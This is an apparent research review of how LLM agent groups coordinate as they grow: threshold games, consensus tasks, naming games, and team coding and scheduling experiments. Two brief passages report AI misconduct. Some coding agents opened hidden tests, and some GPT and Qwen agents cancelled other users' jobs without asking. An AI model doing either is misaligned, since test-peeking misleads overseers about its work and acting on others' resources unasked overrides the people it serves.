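When the risk is below one half, a player is not better off giving, even if the others are certain to give. Above one half, the game becomes a coordination game, and the confidence a player needs that the others will give falls quickly as the risk rises.

| Risk of disaster if the target is missed | Chance needed that all five others give | Confidence needed in each of them |
|---|---|---|
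| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

Agents with any doubt about the others should therefore give little at a risk of 0.5 and much more at 0.9. Huynh and colleagues tested groups of six copies of the same model, using one model from each of five companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, xAI's Grok 4.20, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Four of the five models gave roughly an equal share at every risk level above zero. Four of the five also gave when the risk was zero, although doing so could only lower their own earnings.

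In separate questions, several models correctly identified when giving earned more and when it didn't, but they kept giving about the same amount when they played. Misunderstanding the game therefore does not fully explain their choices.

This is the strongest evidence for a fixed habit. The original prompt encouraged it by calling the loss a "disaster" and hinting twice at an equal split, but removing the hints or using more neutral words made little difference. Telling agents that only their own final payment mattered reduced what most models gave at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna changed from giving little at low risk to giving an equal share at high risk. The habit therefore depends partly on what the agent thinks its goal is, but for most of these models not on the risk.

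Tests with scripted partners led to the same conclusion. When all five partners gave nothing, the group could not reach the target, and when all five gave the maximum, it reached the target without the model's help. The best response in both cases was to give nothing, but no model did so consistently. Two models kept giving after the result was settled.

Copies of an agent that gives out of habit look well coordinated when grouped together, but they can fail when grouped with agents that have other habits. If all six players give 2 per round, the pool reaches exactly the target of 120. If one player gives nothing in the last round, the pool ends at 118 and the group misses the target. At a risk of 0.9, the other five players' average earnings then drop from 20 to 2, and the player who held back earns only 2.2 on average. In mixed groups, Huynh and colleagues found that one agent that stopped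 giving in the last round often made the group fail. Groups that had already given more than their share could still reach the target.

In another simulation, agents copied models that earned more. In a population of six agents, copying favoured the model that gave least. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, copying favoured a model that gave exactly an equal share, provided the risk was moderate or high. The larger population helped here, but the number of agents who depended on each other stayed at six.

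*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) compared groups of up to 64 agents in three games. Simulated users could choose between agents with selfish and collective instructions, and successful choices spread. In groups of 64, selfish instructions came to dominate in every game and the groups did badly. In groups of four, collective instructions remained common in two of the games. Group size did affect the outcome, but free riding explains this better than doubt about whether others would cooperate. Selfish agents spread because they earned more than their partners, and selfishness would have been just as profitable if everyone else had promised to cooperate.

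### Adding a player to a security dilemma

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had AI agents play a game about armed conflict, and conflict broke out in 65 percent of games with two agents and 81.3 percent of games with three. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended after the first attack. Games lasted at most ten periods, but the agents did not know the limit. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games per condition.

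Adding a third agent could have increased conflict without making the others more fearful. If each agent attacks independently with a probability of about 41 percent, conflict will occur in 65 percent of games with two agents and 79 percent of games with three, because one more agent might attack. The three-agent figure is within two games of the observed result.

However, the agents' choices were not fully independent. Both sides attacked at once in about half of the two-agent conflicts, compared with a quarter if they had chosen independently. When agents tend to act alike, adding another raises the chance of conflict by less than a calculation that assumes independence suggests, so some of the increase may be a real change in behavior. The agents' private reasoning somewhat supports this, since they focused more on vulnerability and striking first when there were three players. With 80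 games per condition, there is too little data to determine how much of the increase came from changed behavior and how much from having another agent who could attack.

The payoffs also make this a poor test of the stag hunt argument. Chupilkin gave the agents a ranking of outcomes but no numerical payoffs. Attacking a peaceful opponent ranked highest, followed by peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. With this ranking, a single period of the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Repetition could turn it into a coordination game if agents value lasting peace above one successful attack, but the ranking alone isn't enough to determine whether they should.

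When Chupilkin told two agents that there would be exactly ten periods, every game ended in conflict, which suggests that the agents treated the game as a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a known last round gives both players a reason to defect at the end, and therefore earlier too. It gives them no such reason in a stag hunt, because hunting stag is still the best reply to a partner who hunts stag. The agents explicitly used the prisoner's dilemma argument in their reasoning. In games without a known end, public messages reduced conflict to 42.5 percent, so doubt about the other side probably played some part in those games.

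### No direct test of group size

Nobody has published a direct test of the central prediction, that AI agents in a minimum-effort game choose lower efforts as their number grows. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* comes closest. It tested the weakest-link game with 6, 16 and 20 players as well as the standard 10, always in two equal groups, but it reports the effect of group size only as an average over six different games. That average was practically zero, with each extra agent per group moving results 0.001 closer to the best outcome on a scale from 0 to 1.

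An average across all six games could hide a decline in the weakest-link game, since group size may matter less or work differently in the other five. The comparison also starts at six players, and most of the decline in human groups came between two and six, so it would have found little effect of size in people either. The models do differ from people in their level of effort, with many choosing high efforts in groups where people had almost always failed.

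The other experiments do not show how group size affects the choice between a safe and a risky option. Liu and colleagues used groups of two, three and five, but they reversed at least one agent's choices in every group of three or five, so these groups cannot be compared cleanly with pairs in which no choices were reversed. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that the number of agents strongly affects a simple coordination game, but neither option in that game was riskier than the other.

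Part of the missing test could use existing data. The data from the weakest-link experiment are public, so anyone could calculate the lowest effort separately for groups of 6, 10, 16 and 20 players. New runs with two and three agents would cover the group sizes at which human coordination began to fail. These runs should include the leading closed models, which the original experiment left out, and a prompt that gives the payoff rule without recommending high effort. Varying the cost of effort at each group size would show whether agents that choose 10 have weighed the risk or would choose 10 regardless.

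## Agreement in growing populations of AI agents

Experiments with larger populations of AI agents, some with 1,000 members or more, have mostly measured whether the agents reached consensus, not whether they reached the best outcome. The options were equally good for every agent and equally safe, so willingness to take a risk played no part.

Even on agreement, the results conflict. In one experiment 1,000 agents could agree without a leader, and in another 16 agents usually failed.

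### Following the majority

In *Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Half the agents in a group started with one letter, such as k, and half with another, such as z. At each step, a program picked an agent at random and showed it a list of all the other agents with their current letters. The agent then chose which letter to support, with no memory of earlier steps and no instruction in its prompt to agree with the others.

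Groups of 50 agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in all 20 runs, within about ten choices per agent. Those running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did, and those running Llama 3 70B did in only some runs.

One formula describes all the models except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which showed no measurable tendency to follow the majority. Let m be the majority's lead, meaning the share of agents who support k minus the share who support z. The next agent chooses k with probability

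P(m) = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is a function that rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how closely agents follow the majority. If β is 0, they in effect toss a coin. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with one another.

A small majority grows only if β is above 1. Suppose 60 percent of agents support k, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses k with probability 0.55, and the majority tends to shrink. If β is 1, the probability is just under 0.60, so the majority does not grow. If β is 3, the probability is 0.77, and the majority grows quickly.

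Even when every agent supports k, each still has a chance of about e^(−2β) of choosing z at its next turn. If each of N agents chooses once, about N × e^(−2β) of them will therefore switch. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group can become unanimous in a reasonable time only if β is above roughly ½ × ln N, the value at which the expected number of switches is one.

| Agents | β needed for unanimity | Expected switches per round if β is 2 |
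|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 1.96 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.45 | 18 |

The β required for agreement rises with group size, while the measured β generally fell in large groups. The critical group size, where the two meet, was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. An earlier version of the paper gave about 50 for Llama 3 70B and 150 for GPT-4o because it required only that β be above 1.

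A group above its critical size may still come close to agreement. If β is 2, about 98 percent of agents end up supporting the same letter, however large the group. The remaining dissenters rarely all join the majority at the same moment, and the expected wait for full agreement grows exponentially with group size. A task that can tolerate a few dissenters, as a threshold game can, would not face this limit as long as β stayed well above 1.

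Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge and language understanding, had a stronger majority force, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation between majority force and the length of text a model can take in was weaker, at 0.49, and not statistically significant.

De Marzo and colleagues did not give people the letter task, so their results do not show how many people could agree on a letter if they could all see each other's choices. AlphaGalileo's press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* nevertheless concludes that AI agents build consensus significantly better than people, whose informal groups, it says, hold together only up to 150 or 200 members. But that figure, known as Dunbar's number, is an estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain.

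### Reading a long list

Majority force may fall in large groups because models become worse at detecting narrow majorities in long lists. Itkin (2026) tested this explanation in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* by giving six models the same prompt. He reports that they reliably followed a 75 percent majority at every list length, but that some followed a narrow majority less closely as the list grew.

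Itkin then told GPT-4o how many agents supported each letter, and its majority force stopped falling with group size. Without these counts, two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, followed narrow majorities equally well at every list length he tried.

Counting ability does not explain why some models follow the majority and others don't. De Marzo and colleagues showed models a list of letters and asked which letter was more common, without mentioning friends or opinions. In lists of 501 letters with a fairly even split, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 percent of the time, although it had shown no majority force in groups of 50. GPT-4 Turbo, which followed majorities much more closely, was right only 75 percent of the time.

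Itkin also found that GPT-4o did not get worse with longer lists when he asked only which opinion was more common. Both sets of results fit the narrower explanation that some models can find the majority when asked to, but don't do so reliably when asked only to choose an opinion. Giving models the count removes the need to tally the opinions, but it may also imply that the count matters, and Itkin did not fully separate these effects.

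His claim that some models have no critical size also depends on what counts as agreement. He requires only that β stay above 1. DeepSeek's chat model had a β of about 1.9 at every group size, so he lists its limit as infinite. By the stricter test for unanimity, a β of 1.9 is enough for only about 45 agents. A larger group would settle with about 97 percent of its members on the same letter.

### Conventions formed in pairs

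Agents don't need to see the whole population to agree. Flint et al. used a naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters and, according to a summary by the research group NERDS (2026), is never told that it belongs to a group. The amount each agent has to read therefore doesn't grow with the population.

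Running thousands of agents on a language model would be expensive, so Flint et al. first measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history. With two words and a memory of up to five encounters, there are only 1,365 histories. A program could then look up the probabilities instead of running the model at each step. The results closely matched those from direct runs.

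The experiments covered four models and 11 pairs of words. Nearly all the populations settled on one word, and the larger the population, the easier it was to predict which. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won in 60 percent of runs with three agents, 72 percent with ten, 98 percent with 100 and practically all with 1,000. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

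Simple averaging can produce some of this effect, because a slight preference in each agent makes the majority's choice nearly certain in a large population. Suppose each agent first picks word A with probability 0.55, and the population then adopts whichever word more agents picked. Word A wins about 59 percent of the time with 5 agents, 84 percent with 101 and 99.9 percent with 1,001.

But averaging doesn't explain why some populations developed a strong preference when their members had none, or why others settled on the word their members had initially picked less often. Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Agents' responses to recent encounters must have outweighed their initial preferences. This could happen if agents adopted one word more readily than the other after a partner used it.

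Large groups of Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more" never settled on one word, because agreement on either was unstable and agents drifted away from it.

A match on either word earns 100 points, so settling on the less preferred word isn't a coordination failure in the sense of reaching a worse equilibrium. The agents' preference is only a tendency to pick one word more often before they have met any other agents.

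### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) found that much smaller groups often failed to agree. In groups of 4, 8 or 16, each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, the agents each proposed a number and gave a reason, saw what the others had proposed, and then voted on whether to stop. A group succeeded if all its agents held the same number, one of them had started with it, and at least two thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds. The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another.

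In 600 runs where no agent tried to prevent agreement, the groups succeeded 41.6 percent of the time. The success rate fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with 16. Most failed groups ran out of time rather than settling on an invalid number. When the experimenters added agents that tried to prevent agreement, groups succeeded even less often, again mainly because they ran out of time.

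The choice of model made a bigger difference than group size. Of the two small models Berdoz and colleagues used, Qwen3 14B succeeded 67.4 percent of the time and Qwen3 8B succeeded 15.8 percent of the time. Warning the agents about possible saboteurs also made agreement less likely. Qwen3 14B succeeded 59.1 percent of the time with a warning in the prompt and 75.4 percent without one, although there were no saboteurs in either case.

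The success rate fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with 16. If each agent had independently risked spoiling the result, the rate for 16 agents would have been only about 5 percent. The smaller drop suggests that the agents in a group tended to succeed or fail together.

Ordinary software could solve this task almost immediately. Every agent sees all the proposals, so a program could have each one adopt the lowest number from the first round and then vote to stop. The AI agents shared no such rule. They were instructed to look at what most others were proposing, but about 89 percent of groups of four start with four different numbers, so those groups have no most popular number to follow. In the letter task, an agent in a group of 50 always sees a majority, because the other 49 can't split evenly between two letters.

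### Reaching a total together

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* uses a number-guessing task in which groups of 2 to 17 players choose numbers that must add up to a hidden target. They can't communicate or see each other's guesses. After each round they learn whether the total was too high or too low and, in half of the games, by how much. They have 15 rounds to find the target.

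The table shows the average number of rounds needed when players learned the size of the error. Unsolved games count as 15 rounds, and both models reasoned in writing before each guess.

| Players | People | DeepSeek V3.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| 4–7 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 14.6 |
| 10–17 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 14.8 |

DeepSeek V3.1 slowed down about as much as people did as groups grew. Llama 3.3 already did so badly in groups of four to seven that it had little room to get worse in larger ones. When players learned only the direction of the error, some models did better than people in small groups. For example, DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 6.7 rounds in groups of two or three, while people averaged 9.3. The results for the largest groups are less certain because they come from only four sessions.

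People and models differed more clearly in how they reacted to feedback. When told the size of the error, human groups corrected about 77 percent of it on average, while AI groups overshot, correcting by about 139 percent. The AI agents also kept changing their guesses when the group was already close to the target.

Suppose ten players have a total that is 3 too low. One player could solve the game by adding 3, but if all ten do so, the total becomes 27 too high. If all ten change their guesses by the same whole number each round, the total can move only in multiples of ten, so they can never correct an error of 3. The people who never changed their guess reduced this problem. In games that reported the size of the error, they made up 4 percent of players in the smallest groups and 19 percent in the largest.

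Mixing different models made the agents' guesses more varied but did not improve results. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen2.5 14B, to keep its previous guess more often. Groups often did best with versions that kept their guesses some of the time. The group tends to overshoot if every agent changes its guess, and the total stays wrong if none does.

People also improved with practice, solving each successive game 0.6 to 0.9 rounds faster on average, while most of the models improved little or not at all.

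### Why the results differ

| Task | What agents learn about the others | What counts as success | Effect of adding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a letter | Every other agent's current letter | Everyone supports the same letter | Unanimity becomes unlikely above a size that depends on the model |
| Naming game | The words used by their last five partners | At least 98% of recent pairs match | The winning word becomes more predictable |
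| Agreeing on a number | Every agent's proposal and reason | Everyone holds one of the starting numbers, and two thirds vote to stop | Success falls from 46.6% to 33.3% |
| Reaching a total | Only the error in the group's total | The total is exactly right | People and models both take longer |

Part of the difference comes from how many dissenters each task allows. In the naming game, a population counts as agreed when 98 percent of pairs match, which allows about one dissenter per 100 agents, or about ten in a population of 1,000. In the letter task and the task of agreeing on a number, a single dissenter prevents success, so each added agent is another chance to fail, as in a weakest-link project.

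Agents also receive different information in each task. In the naming game, an agent meets one partner at a time, regardless of population size. In the letter task, the list gets longer with each added agent, but it still shows which letter is ahead. Players trying to reach a total see only the combined effect of everyone's guesses, so they can't tell who has already adjusted, and adding players makes this harder to work out.

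Model strength matters too, as the gap between Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B shows. Most of the models in these experiments are small or now well behind the best available, so current systems may not time out or overshoot as they did. Itkin's results for Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that at least the difficulty with long lists has disappeared in some newer models.

Because the experiments differ in several ways, we can't tell how much each difference contributes. A better comparison would give the same model all four tasks, then change one condition at a time. For example, agents trying to agree on a number could start with only two different numbers among them, giving them a majority to follow. If they then succeeded in groups of 16, their earlier failures probably came from the lack of an obvious choice.

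### Agreement on a worse option

Conformity can lead agents to a choice they would reject on their own. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up studies by De Marzo and other colleagues. In one, models that compared the lengths of lines perfectly on their own often gave a wrong answer after learning that a group had chosen it. They conformed more when the prompt described the group as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots.

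In the other study, groups of 50 agents chose between opposing opinions on subjects such as environmental policy. Groups often held a position for a long time even though it went against their members' individual preferences, because early choices had happened to give it a majority. A few agents programmed never to change their position could also win over the rest, who kept that position even after the experimenters removed those few agents.

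De Marzo told Dolan that adding goals or rewards would be "expected to make coordination easier rather than harder". That is plausible if agents are rewarded only for agreeing, as in the naming game. It is less clear when one option is safe and another offers a larger reward, but only if everyone chooses it. If agents follow the majority, the result depends on which option starts ahead. By the averaging calculation above, a large population is almost certain to settle on whichever option each agent is slightly more likely to start with, whether that is the safe one or the one with the larger reward.

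Following the majority could prevent the collapse seen in human groups. If 14 players in the 1990 minimum-effort game choose 7 and one chooses 1, the 14 earn only 10 cents each, and people in this position usually lower their choices. Agents that follow the majority would stay at 7 despite the low payoff, and the agent at 1 would soon join them. But this protection weakens as the group grows. If 1,000 agents choose between 7 and 1 with a majority force of 2, and most choose 7, about 20 will be choosing 1 at any time, and one is enough to keep the group's minimum at 1.

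## AI agents sharing work in teams of different sizes

In a game, experimenters set the payoffs, so they can check whether an agent has good reason to play safe. When agents write software or fill a clinic's calendar, nobody has written the payoffs down, and a team may do worse as it grows even if its members fully trust one another. One possible cause is strategic uncertainty, since an agent may avoid work that is wasted unless others do their part. Another is overhead, the time and computing that agents spend on messages, waiting and clashing edits. Teams can also lose information when a needed fact stays with one agent or reaches the right agent too late.

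### What overhead alone predicts

Even perfectly reliable agents can't speed up a task without limit, because some steps have to wait for others. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply a rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law. If a team can split a share p of the work among s agents, it finishes faster than a single agent by a factor of

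speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a task would take one agent 100 hours, and a team could divide 90 of those hours among its members. Five agents would finish the divisible part in 18 hours and still need 10 hours for the rest, so they would take 28 hours, about 3.6 times as fast as one agent. A thousand agents would need just over 10 hours, and no team could finish in less than 10.

| Share of work that can be split | Speedup with 5 agents | With 20 agents | With 1,000 agents | Limit |
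|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In this formula, an extra agent never makes the task slower. A team that slows down as it grows must be losing time in a way the formula doesn't include.

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the law on teams of up to five copies of one model, which worked on coding tasks with 20 subtasks each. In the most divisible version 18 subtasks were independent, while in the least divisible 16 depended on each other. When the experimenters assigned the subtasks in advance, teams gained most on the divisible tasks and almost nothing on the others, as the law predicts.

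When the agents had to choose their own subtasks, the median speedup was 0.88, which is slower than one agent working alone, compared with 1.36 when subtasks were assigned. Agents that chose their own subtasks edited the same file at the same time, overwrote finished work and started writing functions before the code they depended on existed. Their median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 for teams with assigned subtasks. They also spent more rounds sending messages without finishing anything, and larger teams sent more messages.

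These agents were unsure what the others would do, but they had no safe option. They needed to pick different subtasks, and a list of assignments solved that problem. However, fixed assignments meant that nobody could take over from a slow agent. The slowest member typically delayed a team with assignments by 2.6 seconds per round, compared with 1.4 seconds in teams without them.

Teams also cost more to run. On the least divisible tasks, teams with assignments used 5.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text companies count to meter a model's work) as a single agent and were on average 1.13 times as fast.

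Newer models show a similar pattern. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications, alone and as the lead of a team with up to five helpers at a time. The teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as the same model working alone. A team scored significantly higher in only one of four comparisons, where GPT-6 Sol at medium effort went from 77.6 to 84.9 percent. With a team, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort cost $122 per application instead of $24, took more than twice as long, and scored about the same. Teams of this size didn't make the applications worse, but they often added expense without improving them.

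### Facts that never reach the right agent

Some teams fail even though their members together know everything they need. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave groups of agents a decision to make, with some facts known to everyone and others each known to only one member. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. The shared facts make a town across a bridge look attractive. One agent knows that the river level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact rules out the bridge by itself.

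Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for a single agent with all the facts. Li and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1 in groups of different sizes.

| Agents | Tasks | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 17% | 51% |
| 4 | 58 | 7% | 32% |
| 5 | 5 | 12% | 18% |
| 6 | 5 | 9% | 28% |
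| 7 | 5 | 2% | 2% |

The decline is uneven, and each group size had its own tasks, with only five for each of the larger sizes. But we should expect some decline if a good decision needs every private fact. If each agent mentions its own fact with probability 0.8, all the facts are mentioned 51 percent of the time with three agents and 21 percent with seven. The same arithmetic applies in a weakest-link game, but here the agents risk nothing by mentioning a fact, and they all want the same answer.

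A further experiment confirms that the missing facts caused the errors. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 3.7 percent of the time. When the experimenters required every agent to share all its facts in the first round, accuracy rose to 92.6 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 17.3 to 98.2 percent. A less demanding procedure, in which each agent shared one or two facts and gave a reason to doubt the leading option before anyone voted, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80 percent. Simply asking agents to share everything worked less well, with 46.7 percent accuracy on three tasks.

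The problem is smaller in at least one recent model. Anthropic ran similar tasks with groups of four agents, and its Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for the company's other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

A team can also discuss the right facts without reaching agreement. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, had copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a program that calculates invoices in eight steps. Teams of two and of four succeeded in nine out of ten runs, but teams of eight failed in all ten, always because of rounding. Step 7 required passing the tax on unrounded, and step 8 required rounding once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent wrote both steps and could reconcile them. In the teams of eight, two agents each had one of these instructions, and they discussed rounding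 in every run without agreeing on it.

This happened because the division of labour separated two steps that had to fit together. Size alone did not cause it, since teams of 16 succeeded in all 20 runs of a different task with 16 steps. (Agents in these experiments could open the hidden tests, and some did, so the success rates may be too high.) More trust wouldn't have helped, because each agent had already done its own step correctly.

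Overhead can also grow without causing failures. On another of Destefanis and Aste's tasks, the average number of messages rose from 6 with 2 agents to 71 with 8, and every run succeeded. On the 16-step task, however, teams of 8 and 16 both sent about 47 messages, because the larger teams mostly wrote to everyone at once.

### Building software together

Programmers who work on separate copies of the same code have to rely on changes they can't see yet. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested AI agents in this position. Each agent added a feature to its own copy, and the agents could message each other. The experimenters then merged the copies and ran tests. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

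On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. If each agent's part had an independent 83 percent chance of working, the success rates would have been 69, 57 and 47 percent. If instead each pair of agents had a 68.6 percent chance of being compatible, the rates would have been 69, 32 and 10 percent. The actual rates for three and four agents lie between these two sets of figures, so extra agents probably added both parts that could fail and ways for the parts to conflict.

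Khatua and colleagues read through 50 of the failed runs and assigned a cause to each:

- In 42 percent, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, and the other carried on as if that work did not exist.
- In 32 percent, an agent did not do what it had promised.
- In 26 percent, the agents failed to exchange what they needed to know, for example because one left a direct question unanswered.

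The largest group most resembles strategic uncertainty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that developers train models to distrust claims they cannot verify, which is sensible with strangers but unhelpful when a teammate's work is on another machine. An agent that doubts its teammate's promise has reason to write code that doesn't depend on it. But an agent that simply forgot the promise would write the same code, so we can't tell from the transcripts alone which explanation is right.

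Communication reduced clashes between the agents' edits but did not significantly raise success. In one failed run, the agents carefully agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

Anthropic tested much larger teams in August 2026. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that become part of the program only after somebody merges them.

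The share of pull requests that agents merged fell as teams grew, and it fell steeply for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Part of the decline is predictable overhead, since the number of pairs of agents whose changes might conflict rises from 45 in a team of 10 to 3,160 in a team of 80.

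Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their work but hardly ever edited one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code.

Working alone on one's own files looks like hunting hare, since the result doesn't depend on anyone else. It may also be a sensible division of labour, as it was for Mieczkowski and colleagues' teams with assigned subtasks. To tell which, we would need to know whether the agents passed up shared work that would have made a better game. We can't tell from the games themselves, because they were all bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players. Anthropic also tried telling agents which kinds of team to form, and naming one agent as chief executive whose assignments the others should follow, but neither made much difference.

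Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, provides more direct evidence of caution. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes agents of equal rank that chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file. To prevent two agents from claiming the same task, each had to lock the file before changing it. Twenty agents spent so long waiting for the lock that they completed only as much work as two or three. Removing the lock reduced the waiting, but the agents still became "risk-averse", avoiding hard problems and making small, safe changes.

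Cursor then separated the agents into planners, which divided up the project, and workers, which each completed one task at a time without dealing with other workers. Hundreds of agents could then work on the same program. The new structure may have helped by removing the need for trust, if the agents had doubted one another, by removing most of the overhead, or by giving every hard task to a particular agent.

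Cursor's roles may have worked better than Anthropic's because the software enforced them, while Anthropic only described its roles in a prompt. Destefanis and Aste also found that telling one agent it was the coordinator neither made it the centre of communication nor reliably improved results.

### One agent for each user

In an office, agents that share a resource often work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two setups, one in which each user had a separate agent and one in which a single coordinator served all the users. It used four kinds of task and up to five models. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

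| What the users shared | Agents in a team | Coordinator | Team that could exchange messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 4–16 | 64, 32 | 30, 12 |
| A queue for merging code | 4 | 92, 93 | 81, 78 |
| A clinic's calendar | 17–52 | 84, 74 | 71, 65 |
| A group order or booking | 4–16 | About twice the team's rate | – |

The budget task shows the largest effect of team size. Researchers' computing jobs start automatically in the evening and together need far more tokens than the budget allows. In one scenario, four users' jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. If nobody intervenes, the budget runs out after about five hours with every job roughly a third finished, which is worth nothing. Teams that couldn't exchange messages came close to this outcome, scoring 7 and 2 percent.

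The share of agents that ever acted fell sharply in larger teams. Between 4 and 16 agents, it dropped from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. Despite the 12 extra agents, the number that acted fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 and rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0 for GPT-5.6-sol. Larger teams also scored lower, and Paliskara and colleagues found that this went along with low participation, late starts and, above all, tokens spent on jobs that never finished. However, each team size had different scenarios, so size may not account for the whole drop.

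Strategic uncertainty could produce this result. In the scenario with four users, two have jobs that can easily wait. If only one of those two cancels all their jobs, the other three users still need about twice the budget. If both cancel, the remaining jobs still need 126 million tokens and stop about four fifths of the way through, unless someone else cuts back. An agent that gives up its own user's jobs therefore achieves little unless others do the same.

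But the budget task differs from a stag hunt in two ways. First, each agent would prefer that the others make the cuts, so it has a reason to free ride even if it fully trusts them. Second, any agent could cancel anyone's jobs, so a single agent could have saved the night's work. The GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Opus 5 never did this, and Sonnet 5 rarely did.

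Agents may also have assumed that another agent would handle the problem. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) applies social loafing, a finding from psychology, to AI agents. In social loafing, people try less hard in larger teams because responsibility is spread among more members. A roughly constant number of active agents fits this explanation well. The explanation is nearly the opposite of strategic uncertainty, since these agents would be holding back because they expect too much of the others.

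Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own raised scores at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. The lead helped whether it alone could change jobs or it could only give advice. A lead told to rank jobs strictly by value outperformed the coordinator in teams of 4 and 8. That comparison somewhat favors the lead, because the lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

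In the merge queue, a ranked list of changes seems to have helped more than a leader. Four agents each had a change to get into a software release, and in the hardest scenario one machine had to run all the checks and couldn't finish them in time. Opus 5 teams achieved 65 percent of the best result, compared with 38 percent when they had a lead with no guidance and 97 percent when they had no lead but had a list of which changes mattered most. Sonnet 5 teams improved only from 55 to 67 percent with the list, but reached 95 percent when the experimenters also told them to drop the last item. The results with a list come from only about five runs each.

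In the clinic task, teams whose agents could not message each other sometimes did better than teams whose agents could. The calendar was full, so an agent with an urgent patient had to move someone else's routine appointment to a new time. On the runs that both kinds of team completed, Opus 5 succeeded 81.0 percent of the time without messaging and 69.5 percent with it. For Qwen3.8-max, the figures were 80.9 and 76.5 percent. Agents without messaging could still read the calendar and shared patient notes, which gave them much of the information they would have got from messages.

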